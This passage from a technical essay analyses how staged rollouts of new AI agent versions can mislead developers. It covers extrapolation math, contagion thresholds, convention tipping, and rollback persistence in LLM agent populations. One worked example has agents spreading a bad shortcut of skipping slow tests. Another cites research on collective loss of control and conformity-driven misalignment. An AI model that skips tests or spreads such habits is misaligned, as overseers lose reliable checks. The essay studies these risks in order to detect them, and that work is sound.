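Without both versions, a developer can still compare the average results of the two arms, but it cannot tell which encounters were between copies or how much of δ the comparison includes. At p = 1%, the weight on δ is 0.01 if r is zero and 0.208 if r is 0.2. Comparing the arms at several stages, as LinkedIn does, does not solve the problem, because the difference between the arms changes by (1 − r)(p₂ − p₁)δ from one stage to the next. A developer that assumes random mixing will therefore underestimate δ by a fraction r.

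Incomplete logs can be misleading because the gaps are unlikely to be random. A team's agents usually belong to one request or session, so one log can record all their versions. When agents with different owners meet, each owner may know only its own agent's version. A developer that used only the complete records would then see mostly teammates and conclude that r is close to 1. Encounters through a queue or a market are even harder to record, because the agents may not detect each other. To count them, the operator would have to record which agents used the queue or saw the same prices at about the same time.

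If that is impossible, a developer that upgrades whole accounts can use the share of encounters that occur between copies in the same account as a rough estimate of r. This requires records of which account each copy belongs to, but not which version it runs, so the developer can make the estimate before the rollout starts.

### Tit-for-tat among defectors

Biologists and economists have studied assortment for decades because it can determine whether cooperation spreads. Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003) defines the index used here and connects it to W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), Robert Axelrod and Hamilton had already examined a few cooperative newcomers in a population that always defects, a case that closely resembles a rollout.

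The game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same textbook payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). After each round, there is a 90% chance of another, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. The newcomers play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move.

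Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn an average of 30 each. Two permanent defectors earn an average of 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a permanent defector, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round. There are nine later rounds on average, so its average total is 9. The defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 14.

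If encounters are random and tit-for-tat players are a share p of the population, they average 30p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 21p. Defectors average 14p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 4p. Tit-for-tat therefore does better only when p is greater than 1/17, or about 5.9%. Below that share, tit-for-tat players lose more by cooperating first with defectors than they gain from meeting each other.

Now add assortment. The condition for tit-for-tat to do better becomes

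21r + 17(1 − r)p > 1.

If r is above 1/21, or about 4.8%, the first term is enough by itself, and tit-for-tat can spread from any share. Weaker assortment also helps. At r = 0.03, the minimum share falls from 5.9% to 2.2%.

Partner choice is another way to lower the share of the population that tit-for-tat needs. If each player could look at ten candidates and pick one of its own kind, as in the model of Izquierdo and colleagues, that share would be only about 0.5%. Tit-for-tat would still need some minimum share because the first few newcomers would rarely find one another.

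If an old version always defected and a new one played tit-for-tat, full deployment would raise the average score from 10 to 30. In a 1% rollout with random mixing, however, the new version would average 9.2 and the old one 10.0, so a developer might well withdraw the new version. With r = 0.2, the new version would average 13.4 and be clearly ahead. But teammates have little reason to defect against each other. The dilemma arises mainly between strangers, and if their agents meet at random, the new version would still be slightly behind in a 5% rollout, at 10.05 against 10.20.

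## Extrapolating from a partial rollout to full deployment

Observing enough encounters between copies can take months, and some encounters, such as those through a queue or a market, may never appear in the logs. A developer could instead measure the fleet's average outcome, such as its incident rate, at several small rollout fractions and extend the trend to 100%. For two-agent encounters, the average follows the quadratic F(p) given earlier, and three points determine a quadratic. In principle, the developer can therefore calculate the incident rate at full deployment from measurements at 0%, 5% and 10%, without knowing which agents met.

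Cortez and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their method gives the right answer on average if its assumptions hold, but a single forecast from a small rollout can be far off.

### Why the average is a polynomial

The method assumes that each agent's outcome depends only on its own version and the versions of some set of other agents. The developer doesn't need to know which agents are in the set, but the set has to stay the same throughout the rollout.

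It also assumes that interactions involve only small groups. An agent's outcome is a baseline plus separate contributions from groups in which every agent runs the new version. The largest group that can contribute has β agents, and a group can include the agent whose outcome it affects. If β = 1, each upgrade adds a fixed amount regardless of which version the other agents run, so there is no interaction effect. The two-agent encounters in the earlier examples have β = 2.

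β limits the size of the groups, not their number, so an agent that deals with 50 others one at a time still has β = 2. As an example of a higher value, Cortez and colleagues imagine a social platform that tests a "hangout room" for up to five users. Everyone in the room can affect everyone else's experience, so β = 5.

Finally, the developer has to choose at random which agents to upgrade. It can assign each agent a fixed random number between 0 and 1 and upgrade the agent when the rollout fraction reaches that number. Agents that upgrade early then keep the new version at later stages, as in an ordinary rollout.

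Under these assumptions, all the agents in a group of s run the new version with probability p^s, so the group adds a constant times p^s to the expected average. Adding up all the groups gives a polynomial in p whose highest power is p^β. This polynomial has β + 1 unknown coefficients, so β + 1 measurements determine them. The average before the rollout is one measurement, and β rollout stages provide the rest.

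### A forecast from three averages

The estimator is a weighted sum of the measured averages. The weights come from Lagrange interpolation, a standard way of drawing a polynomial through given points. To forecast the average at p = 1, the weight on stage t is the product, over every other stage s, of

(1 − p_s)/(p_t − p_s).

With β = 2 and stages at 0%, 5% and 10%, the weight on the 10% stage is (1 × 0.95)/(0.10 × 0.05) = 190. The same calculation gives −360 for the 5% stage and 171 for the baseline. The weights add up to 1, so if all three averages are equal, the forecast equals them too. Subtracting the baseline from the forecast gives the total effect. In simulations, Cortez and colleagues got less variable estimates by using the share of individuals actually treated instead of the planned share.

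In the earlier invented example, where copies have incidents in 3.0% of their encounters with each other, the fleet's average is 1.0% before the rollout, 0.9955% at the 5% stage and 1.002% at the 10% stage. The forecast is

171 × 1.0 − 360 × 0.9955 + 190 × 1.002 = 3.0,

which is exactly the incident rate at full deployment. But the whole forecast depends on differences of less than 0.01 percentage points. If an engineer rounds the averages to two decimal places, all three become 1.00% and the forecast is 1.00%.

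### How errors grow

Real averages contain random errors, and the weights multiply them. If each average has an independent error of about 0.01, the typical error in the forecast is 0.01 times the square root of 171² + 360² + 190², or about 4.4.

If a fleet has a million encounters a day and an incident rate of about 1%, the standard error of a week's average is only 0.0038 percentage points. But after a week at each of the three stages, the forecast has a standard error of about 1.7 points, nearly as large as the 2-point increase the team is trying to detect. The team would need more than five weeks at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

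If the logs record both agents' versions, measuring the incident rate between copies directly is far more precise than extrapolating. A week at 10% includes about 70,000 encounters between copies, enough to measure their 3.0% incident rate with a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. The extrapolation uses more data, but its standard error is about 26 times as large because it relies on fleet averages in which at most 1% of encounters are between copies.

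The next table gives the standard error of the estimated total effect as a multiple of the standard error of each average. It assumes that the stages are evenly spaced, starting from the baseline, and that the errors are equal and independent.

| Highest stage | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | 1,860 | 149,000 |
| 10% | 14 | 441 | 17,200 |
| 20% | 7.1 | 98 | 1,820 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 10 | 62 |

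Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2025) report in *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* that extrapolating from a rollout whose highest stage is p multiplies the variance by about (β/p)^(2β), which they call "prohibitively high" when β is above 1 and p is small. At p = 10%, the factor is 100 for β = 1, 160,000 for β = 2 and 729 million for β = 3. Halving the highest stage multiplies the number of encounters needed for the same precision by 4, 16 and 64, respectively.

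A 50% stage makes the method much more practical. With β = 2 and a week each at 0%, 25% and 50%, the standard error in the example is about 0.04 points. Extrapolation can therefore be useful before the last step of a rollout, but half the fleet already runs the new version by then.

More stages make it possible to fit a higher β, but they don't make the fit precise. LinkedIn's five stages from 1% to 20%, together with the baseline, give six averages, enough for β = 5. The weight on the 1% stage would then be 9.8 million, so one extra incident per 10 million encounters at that stage would move the forecast by 98 percentage points.

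If the team keeps β low, extra stages can help average out measurement noise. But Cortez and colleagues prove that with β = 1 and no such noise, the best unbiased estimate uses only the first and last stages, because individuals upgraded in one stage stay upgraded in all later ones.

### Fitting too simple a curve

A team could avoid these large weights by fitting a straight line, which amounts to assuming β = 1. If it draws the line through the baseline and one stage at p, the line's estimate of the total effect in two-agent encounters is

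2(Y_NO − Y_OO) + pδ.

The true total effect includes all of δ, so the line misses a fraction 1 − p of the interaction effect. In the example, the true incident rate at full deployment is 3.0%, but a line through the averages at 0% and 10% forecasts 1.02%. A line through the averages at 0% and 5% forecasts 0.91%, which would be an improvement on the old version.

With a week of data at each stage, the forecast from the line through 0% and 10% has a standard error of only 0.05 points, but it is wrong by 2 points. The quadratic forecast is right on average, but its standard error is 1.7 points, so the typical error of the two methods is about the same. The line is more dangerous because its small standard error would make the team confident in a forecast that always leaves out most of the interaction between copies.

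The same problem arises at higher orders. If a fault requires three copies and the team fits a quadratic through 0%, 5% and 10%, the forecast misses 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of the harm. Cortez and colleagues recommend choosing a low β when the true value is unknown, as statisticians commonly do when fitting polynomials. This helps limit variance, but a team that follows the advice for a safety decision assumes that larger groups of copies don't interact.

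A small rollout may not produce enough data to show which β is right. With one extra stage, a team can check whether four averages lie on a quadratic. But suppose it spends a week at each of four evenly spaced stages from 0% to 10%, with 7 million encounters a week and an incident rate of about 1%. It could then reliably detect a three-agent effect only if that effect added more than 200 percentage points to the incident rate at full deployment, which is impossible. At this scale, the team therefore has to choose β from its knowledge of how the agents work. That may be reasonable for a market where agents trade in pairs, but it is much harder to justify for a repository that 20 agents share. Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues leave the choice of β outside the scope of their paper.

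### Interactions that are not low-order

Cortez and colleagues warn that the low-order assumption does not generally allow for thresholds, where behaviour changes once enough agents have the new version, or for saturation, where further upgrades stop making a difference. In either case, β can be as large as the number of agents that affect one another.

Quadratic extrapolation can fail badly when an effect saturates. Suppose groups of ten agents each share a queue, and a single new-version agent is enough to delay everyone's jobs in its group. At a rollout share of p, the share of delayed groups is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which is 40% at a 5% rollout, 65% at 10% and 100% at full deployment. Fitting a quadratic to the values at 0%, 5% and 10% gives a forecast of −2,070% at full deployment, even if the measurements are perfect. The curve bends downwards between 5% and 10%, and the quadratic continues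 that bend all the way to 100%.

This failure is fairly harmless, because the forecast outcome is impossible and the delays are obvious well before full deployment. A threshold is more dangerous because the averages can stay flat below it, and a polynomial fitted to flat averages predicts no change.

### Results in simulations

The published simulations test how the method performs when its assumptions are correct. For each population size, Cortez and colleagues generated 30 random networks in which a few individuals had far more connections than most, and simulated 100 rollouts on each network. They gave the estimator the true β and added no measurement noise, so the only randomness came from the networks and from which individuals received the treatment.

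In a comparison with several methods that use only the final stage, extrapolation was the only one without bias. The other methods were the usual difference between the treated and untreated groups, the same difference restricted to individuals with at least 75% of their neighbours in their own group, and regressions on the number or proportion of treated neighbours. These remained biased however large the population or the treated share, even though all but the first use information about who is connected to whom. With β = 2, however, the variance of the extrapolation rose when the treated share was small.

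Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated outcomes on real networks. One network contained 14,436 DVDs sold on Amazon, linked when customers often bought them together. With β = 1, extrapolation was unbiased and had very small variance. With β = 2, its errors were similar to those of the team's new two-stage designs, which concentrate the treatment in part of the network, and slightly smaller when few products received the treatment.

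With β = 3 and 10% of the products treated, the mean squared error was 38, or a typical error of about 6.2. The simulation's settings imply a true effect of about 2.25, so the typical error was nearly three times the effect. The best two-stage design that used no information about the network reduced the mean squared error to 0.32, or a typical error of about 0.6, but introduced some bias.

Many fleets have far more than 14,436 agents, which would reduce the error. But these simulations left out measurement noise, and β would be unknown in a real rollout.

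### Effects that a rollout estimates well

Extrapolation is difficult because it requires estimating outcomes for a mixture of agents that the rollout never produced. Karwa and colleagues make this precise by distinguishing two kinds of effect. An expected effect averages outcomes over some rule for assigning treatments, such as giving the new version to a random 10% of agents. An average effect, in their terms, compares two fixed conditions. The total effect is an average effect because it compares every agent having the new version with none having it.

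At a 10% rollout, the ordinary comparison between the new and old arms estimates the expected effect of an agent's own upgrade on its results when a random tenth of the other agents run the new version. Every agent provides evidence about this effect, whatever mixture of versions it meets. The sample needed grows only polynomially with the number of agents that affect each one. If each agent has d contacts and few pairs of agents have a contact in common, the variance grows roughly as d².

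Karwa and colleagues prove that unbiased estimators need a sample that grows exponentially with the number of contacts. This result does apply to the total effect, however, unless the developer makes assumptions about how outcomes in different mixtures relate or takes account of who meets whom when it assigns versions. At a 10% rollout with random assignment, each additional contact multiplies the sample needed by about ten.

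A developer can observe the whole fleet on the old version before the rollout starts, so only the all-new condition is rare. This is an advantage over the experimenters in that analysis, who also need to find units with no treated contacts.

Recording only whether each agent has at least one treated contact does not solve the problem either. Many agents would meet that condition, but the comparison group would be untreated agents with no treated contacts, which become exponentially rare as the number of contacts grows. A more serious problem for a fleet is that one new-version contact may have a very different effect from a full set of them.

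Karwa and colleagues also simulated outcomes with separate parts for a unit's own treatment, its neighbours' treatment and the interaction between the two. With their settings, these parts average 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 when everyone has the treatment, so the total effect is about 1.1. At a 50% rollout, the difference between treated and untreated units is 0.6, which is the unit's own part plus half the interaction. A larger sample makes the estimate of this difference more precise but does not bring it closer to 1.1.

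The low-order assumption reduces the data needed by relating outcomes in mixed groups to outcomes at full deployment. Suppose 20 other agents affect each agent, always in two-agent encounters. At a 10% rollout, the probability that an agent and its 20 contacts are all new is one in 10^21, so a team will almost never observe such a group. Because each encounter involves two agents, β = 2, and the variance factor for extrapolation is 160,000, which is large but manageable for a big enough fleet. The data needed now grows exponentially with β instead of with the number of contacts. If all 21 agents could interact at once, β would be 21 and the assumption would not reduce the data needed.

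### Using other information about the agents

Accounting for known differences between agents (covariates), such as the type of task or an agent's incident rate before the rollout, can also reduce the error. *Covariate Adjustment Cannot Hurt* (Wang and Li, 2026) applies this idea under the same low-order assumption. It starts from SNIPE, an estimator that needs only one rollout stage but requires a record of which agents can affect which others.

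SNIPE multiplies each individual's outcome by a weight that depends on which of its neighbours have the treatment. Wang and Li subtract a prediction based on covariates from each outcome before applying the weights. Because the weights average zero over all possible random assignments, this doesn't change the estimate on average, but a good prediction removes part of the noise.

Choosing the prediction by ordinary regression can increase the estimate's variance, because regression does not account for the links between individuals. In a small example with two connected individuals and one isolated one, repeated many times, regression raises the variance by a third. Wang and Li instead choose the adjustment with the largest estimated reduction in variance. They prove that in large, sparsely connected networks, this never does worse than no adjustment. In their simulations, the gains were largest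 when covariates explained much of the variation in outcomes.

They did not test covariate adjustment with the multi-stage extrapolation, but a rough calculation shows how much it could help. If covariates explained 90% of the variance in outcomes, the standard error would fall by a factor of about 3.2, from 1.7 to about 0.5 points in the two-agent example. Raising the highest stage from 10% to 20% helps more, reducing the error by a factor of 4.5. Covariates are also unlikely to explain that much of the variance when the outcome is a rare incident that is hard to predict.

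### Changes between stages

The extrapolation treats every difference between stages as an effect of the rollout fraction. Suppose an unusually busy week adds one incident per 10,000 encounters, or 0.01 percentage points. The forecast rises from 3.0% to 4.9% if this happens during the 10% stage of the example, and falls to −0.6% if it happens during the 5% stage. A steady rise of 0.01 points from each stage to the next would add only 0.2 points to the forecast, because most of the resulting errors cancel.

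Cortez and colleagues suggest estimating such changes from individuals who stay in their baseline condition throughout, then subtracting the estimate. A developer could approximate this by subtracting the change in the old-version agents' average. Some of these agents have met new ones, so the correction also removes part of the new version's effect. In two-agent encounters, Y_NO − Y_OO is then counted once instead of twice, which changes the forecast in the example from 3.0% to 3.1%.

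This small bias is well worth accepting because subtracting one average from the other cuts the standard error from 1.7 to about 0.3 points. Most of the fleet's encounters are between old agents, so the two averages share most of their random noise, which the subtraction cancels. A developer that cannot record which agents met each other should therefore prefer the corrected version, though it still depends on β being 2.

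The correction works only for changes that affect both versions equally. It would not remove a change in the new version's own behaviour, such as its copies learning one another's habits from shared files over several weeks. The copies at the 10% stage would then behave differently from those at the 5% stage, and the averages would no longer lie on one curve.

Changes in who receives the upgrade cause a similar problem. If a company upgrades its own staff first, as GitLab does, results from that stage do not belong on the same curve as results from the later, random stages, because staff may have different tasks and meet one another more often than customers do.

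Assortment is less of a problem if it stays constant. With assortment r, the fleet's average in two-agent encounters is

F(p) = Y_OO + 2p(Y_NO − Y_OO) + [p² + rp(1 − p)]δ.

This is still a quadratic in p, and its value at p = 1 doesn't depend on r. Three averages therefore give the right forecast even if the developer doesn't know r, as long as r is the same at every stage and copies on one team affect each other the same way copies with different owners do. If r changes from 0.2 at the 5% stage to zero at the 10% stage, the forecast in the invented example falls from 3.0% to about −4.5%.

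## Thresholds that a small rollout cannot reveal

Some collective behaviour hardly changes until the new version reaches a certain share of the fleet, called a threshold or tipping point, and then changes abruptly. Averages measured below this threshold are flat, so extrapolating from them would miss the change. Thresholds can arise when something spreads from copy to copy, when the other agents can no longer compensate for the new ones, or when a minority that never changes its behaviour overturns a convention.

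### Spreading from copy to copy

Suppose new-version agents copy a bad shortcut, such as skipping a slow test, when they see it in another agent's notes, while old-version agents ignore it. Before someone corrects it, an agent with this habit exposes c other agents to the shortcut. Under random mixing, a share p of those agents run the new version, so each case causes

R = cp

further cases on average. Epidemiologists call R the reproduction number.

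If R is below 1, every chain of cases dies out, after an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) cases, including the first. If R is above 1, a chain can keep growing until most of the agents it reaches already have the habit. A large outbreak eventually reaches a share z of new-version agents, where z = 1 − e^(−Rz). The formula holds because an agent that meets the shortcut Rz times on average has probability e^(−Rz) of never meeting it. With c = 8, R reaches 1 at a rollout fraction of 12.5%.

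| Rollout fraction | R | Average chain | New-version agents reached by a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.1 agents | – |
| 5% | 0.4 | 1.7 agents | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 5 agents | – |
| 15% | 1.2 | – | 31% |
| 20% | 1.6 | – | 64% |
| 50% | 4 | – | 98% |
| 100% | 8 | – | over 99.9% |

If the number of further cases each agent causes varies randomly around its average, about two thirds of chains at a 5% rollout end with the first agent. An engineer would see scattered lapses in the logs and could reasonably attribute them to chance. At 20%, each first case has a 64% chance of starting a large outbreak. In a fleet of 10,000 agents, that outbreak would reach about 1,280 of the 2,000 on the new version. On LinkedIn's schedule, the threshold falls between the last two stages.

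*Epidemic Transmission Modelling on the Birth-death Evolving Network with Indirect Contacts* (2026) shows that such a threshold can be sharp. It simulates a general epidemic at nine infection rates, ten times each, starting with ten infected individuals. Some infections remained at the end at every rate above the calculated threshold, and none remained at or below it.

Unsafe behaviour that spreads between AI agents through messages or files could follow the same pattern, according to a model in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The model can include several types of agent, which matters in a rollout because old-version agents may be only partly resistant. If old agents copied the shortcut 5% of the time and then passed it on as new ones do, R would be 8 × [p + 0.05(1 − p)], and the threshold would fall from 12.5% to 7.9%. Wu and colleagues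 warn that limited capacity, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can also move the threshold, so a developer would have to estimate R in its own fleet. Their experiments test a single handover between agents, so they don't show a real cascade.

Assortment can remove the threshold. With r = 0.2, R becomes 8 × (0.2 + 0.8p), which is above 1 even in the smallest rollout. But if the assortment comes from small teams, a chain soon reaches all the teammates' agents and can continue only through strangers' agents. The developer would see outbreaks stay within one team and could wrongly conclude that they never spread further.

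Some behaviour spreads only when an agent sees it in several others. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated social networks of 1,000 agents running a small Mistral model. They told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared one of four political posts, and asked whether it would share the post too. When agents had two contacts on average, the reach of three of the posts rose smoothly as the researchers increased the number of agents that shared them at the start. The fourth post, about gun rights, jumped to about 73% of agents when 1.6% shared it at the start.

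The difference came from agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun post, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. The model and network were the same for all four posts, so a developer can't assume that a threshold measured for one behaviour applies to another.

### When the other agents can no longer compensate

A fleet can also look healthy because the old-version agents are compensating for the new ones. Suppose agents share two identical servers, and every new-version agent picks the same one. If enough of the other agents notice the queue and move to the second server, the load stays even until the new version reaches 50% of the fleet. Once the new version's share p exceeds 50%, the busier server carries at least p of the load, whatever the other agents do.

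The fleet's average may therefore show no effect at a 5%, 20% or even 50% rollout. This makes thresholds harder to detect than reversals in two-agent encounters, which a developer with enough data would see by 50% at the latest.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran an experiment with this structure. In each round, every player chose one of two identical roads. A road's travel time rose with its share of the traffic, from 20 minutes when it was nearly empty to 100 minutes when everyone took it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Before each choice, players saw a message that named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round and warned that many drivers were expected to switch to it.

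When 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini played, about 96% avoided the recommended road and crowded onto the other. The median travel time was 95 minutes, compared with 64 when the message had no warning. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching while the others stayed put, but few switched. The pattern continued when the researchers extended the runs from 60 rounds to 100.

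Groups of 20 people who saw the same message stayed close to an even split. The researchers then ran 24 groups of 20, mixing people and agents, for 40 rounds. Eight groups had 5 agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. The table gives the averages, with travel times in minutes.

| Agents among 20 players | Imbalance | Whole group | People | Agents | People's choices of the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
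| 0 (separate groups) | 0.09 | 61.8 | 61.8 | – | 51% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 0.26 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |
| 20 (separate runs) | about 0.47 | about 96 | – | about 96 | – |

If this had been a rollout, the group's average would hardly have changed up to 50% deployment. It would then have risen by 9 minutes at 75% and by another 25 minutes at full deployment.

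People kept the average low by taking the recommended road, which the agents avoided. When five agents all choose the same road, two thirds of the 15 people have to take the other one to balance them, and 65% did. With ten agents, all ten people have to take it. With 15 agents, the imbalance cannot fall below 0.25 if the agents all choose the same road. Comparing agents' journey times with people's reveals the problem sooner than the group's average does. Agents' journeys took nine minutes longer than people's when each made up half the group, but there was no difference when agents made up 25%.

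The other players were people, who adapted during the session. An old model version might not adapt in the same way. The all-agent groups were also run separately, at a different time and without the cash bonuses people received for short journeys. The jump between 15 and 20 agents is therefore weaker evidence than the differences among the mixed groups.

In another part of the study, which used only software, Ezaki and colleagues varied how many of 20 copies of GPT-5.4 mini received the warning. The rest saw only the previous travel times. About 70% of the agents chose the road that had been less crowded when none were warned, compared with about 4% when all were. The median travel time was 71 minutes with no warned agents, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with 20.

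A developer that gradually replaced the first kind of agent with the second would therefore have seen an improvement at 25%, and at 50% the result would still have been slightly better than at the start. The two habits roughly cancel each other when about 30% of agents have the warning. If both kinds of agent kept their habits, the average would follow a quadratic in p, which a developer could in principle extrapolate. If the old agents adapted as people did, the early averages would contain almost no information about what happens above 50%.

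The problem can also appear from one model to the next. When the message had no warning, copies of GPT-5.4 mini split fairly evenly between the roads. Copies of the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road in all five runs, and their travel times averaged 92 minutes. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more when the message included the warning, but this added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their travel times.

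### When a minority overturns a convention

Agents that work together need conventions, such as a format for status reports, and using the same one often matters more than which one they use. If a new version keeps using its own format, its reports will at first not match the others. But old-version agents respond to what they see other agents do, and once enough of them switch to the new format, the rest have more reason to switch too.

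Researchers study this process with the naming game. Two agents at a time each pick a word without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ, and each agent remembers its last few encounters. Once everyone uses the same word, the researchers introduce committed agents, which always use a different word. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the rest switch to that word.

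In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured critical shares for four language models, using names of emotions as the competing words. They used a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the population average, and confirmed that it reproduced their simulations. Among DeepSeek agents, a committed 3% could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. For a different pair of words, the critical shares were 21% in one direction and 29% in the other. One convention collapsed without any committed agents, and no number of them could restore it.

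A 5% rollout can be above the threshold for one convention and far below it for another. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that thresholds in earlier work ranged from 2% to 67% for AI agents, compared with 10% to 40% in theoretical models and about 25% in experiments with people. The figure from human experiments would therefore be a poor guide for a fleet.

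The critical share also depends on the number of agents. Flint and colleagues found that it can vary a lot between runs in small populations, and that it may rise or fall as the population grows before it settles. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports that population size matters even when no agent is committed. As the number of GPT-4o agents increased, one word in a pair won 63%, 72%, 98% and finally 100% of runs. With another pair, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few dozen copies in an early rollout may therefore settle on a different convention from the thousands in a full deployment.

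The critical share also depends on which agents are committed. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on networks where some had far more contacts than others. On the most uneven network, the median critical share was 3% if the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% if their positions were random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. A rollout that starts with the heaviest users could therefore tip a fleet at a much smaller share than a random rollout would need, while one that starts with the least active accounts could look safe for much longer.

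Dhayalkar (2026) came to a different conclusion about networks in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, using a different task in which agents revised how strongly they believed true or false claims. In simulations with 10,000 agents, the network's connectivity explained almost none of the outcome. Small shifts in each exchange added up, and populations of four of the eight models became confident of false claims. This kind of drift depends more on time than on the rollout fraction, so a short stage could miss it at any value of p.

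These experiments with committed agents probably overstate how easily a new version would change a fleet's convention. Committed agents never adapt, but a real new version may often follow the majority. The old convention could then survive full deployment, because each upgraded agent would join a fleet that already follows it.

### What a rollback restores

A rollback returns p to its old value, but the fleet's behaviour may not follow. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They showed one agent at a time a list of the opinions that all the others supported, and asked which it would support. The probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

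P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here m is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is the model's own preference. If β is above 1 and h is small enough, the group has two stable states and tends to stay in whichever it is already in.

For example, take β = 1.5 and h = 0. Suppose new-version agents always support the first opinion, and most old-version agents start with the second. Under the equation that De Marzo and colleagues derive for groups with stubborn members, the share of old-version agents that keep the second opinion is 93% before the rollout, 89% when the rollout fraction p is 5% and 83% when p is 8%. This majority disappears when p reaches about 8.9%, and at 10% only about 7% of old-version agents still hold the second opinion. If the developer then rolls back the new version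 completely, the share stays at about 7%, because the old-version agents see a majority for the first opinion and follow it.

In one experiment, on how to classify gender, 35 stubborn agents changed the majority opinion among 50 others, which kept their new position after the researchers removed the stubborn ones. In another, on energy policy, the researchers added 225 stubborn agents to a different group of 50, which returned to its original view once they were removed. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs were in the range where two states are stable, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the ChatGPT model. But the agents had no task or memory, and they didn't see their own previous opinion. In real work, a bad convention may cause failures that push agents back towards a good one.

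Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found similar persistence in groups of 30 agents that judged claims about the next day's temperature. They gradually raised the share of permanent believers until the whole group accepted a claim, then lowered it to zero, and the group still believed the claim. The difference between the group's behavior as the share rose and as it fell was largest for implausible claims, which took the most pressure to establish.

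A rollback is more likely to work for the other two mechanisms. If it brings R below 1, an outbreak dies out, although notes describing the shortcut may remain in shared files for a later version to find. Crowding can also be reversible. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with plain travel times halfway through a run, almost all the agents switched at once from the crowded road to the other one. That road was crowded at first, but travel times fell from an average of 92 minutes to between 67 and 74 over the following rounds.

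Once old-version agents have adopted a new convention, removing the new version doesn't remove the convention. A rollback partway through a change can also create a new problem. Flint and colleagues withdrew committed agents at that stage in populations with three available conventions. In many cases the change continued without them, but in 3–13% of cases the third convention, which nobody had promoted, took over.

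### Identical populations that end differently

Even above a threshold, a rollout may go well by luck. In the spreading example, a first case at a 20% rollout has a 36% chance of dying out. If only one such case occurs during that stage, the developer could easily see nothing unusual. At full deployment, that chance falls to about 0.03%.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 13 models that measured how much luck matters. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents judged the songs independently. In 16 other populations of 720 agents each, agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and in half of these populations the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

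When agents judged independently, random halves of the population gave almost the same results. When they saw earlier recommendations, populations of the same model made different songs popular. For all 13 models, with the sorted list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. In an earlier experiment with people, later choices moved back towards the songs that people liked independently in 15 of 16 groups. The AI populations showed no such consistent correction, but the comparison is rough because the people had heard and downloaded the songs.

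Populations of models that reason before they answer were less unpredictable than populations of the other models, which were nearly twice as unpredictable. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also tended to herd less. A current frontier model may therefore vary less between runs than these averages suggest.

Banerjee and Moghaddas found the widest variation close to a threshold, where the same claim under identical conditions won over nearly the whole group in some runs and few agents in others. A successful rollout near a threshold is one draw from a wide range of possible outcomes, and a second rollout of the same version at the same fraction could turn out differently. Millions of logged encounters don't solve this problem if they all come from one fleet that happened to settle on an outcome early.

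### Warning signs below a threshold

A developer may be able to predict some thresholds from a small rollout. In the spreading example, the average chain grows from 1.7 agents at p = 5% to 5 agents at p = 10%. One divided by the average chain length is 1 − cp, which falls in a straight line as p rises and reaches zero at the threshold, so the developer could estimate the threshold from chains observed at a small p. With 1,000 traced chains at p = 5%, the standard error of the estimate is about half a percentage point, and with 20 chains it is more than 3 points. But to trace the chains, the developer has to know what is spreading and which agent passed it to which.

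Compensation also changes the behaviour of the old agents before the threshold is reached. If all new-version agents choose the same server, keeping the load even requires 53% of old agents to use the other one at a 5% rollout, 63% at 20% and 100% at 50%. A developer that tracked this share could see the old agents' remaining capacity to compensate shrink while the fleet's average was still normal. At a 5% rollout, though, the change from 50% to 53% would be easy to miss or attribute to something else.

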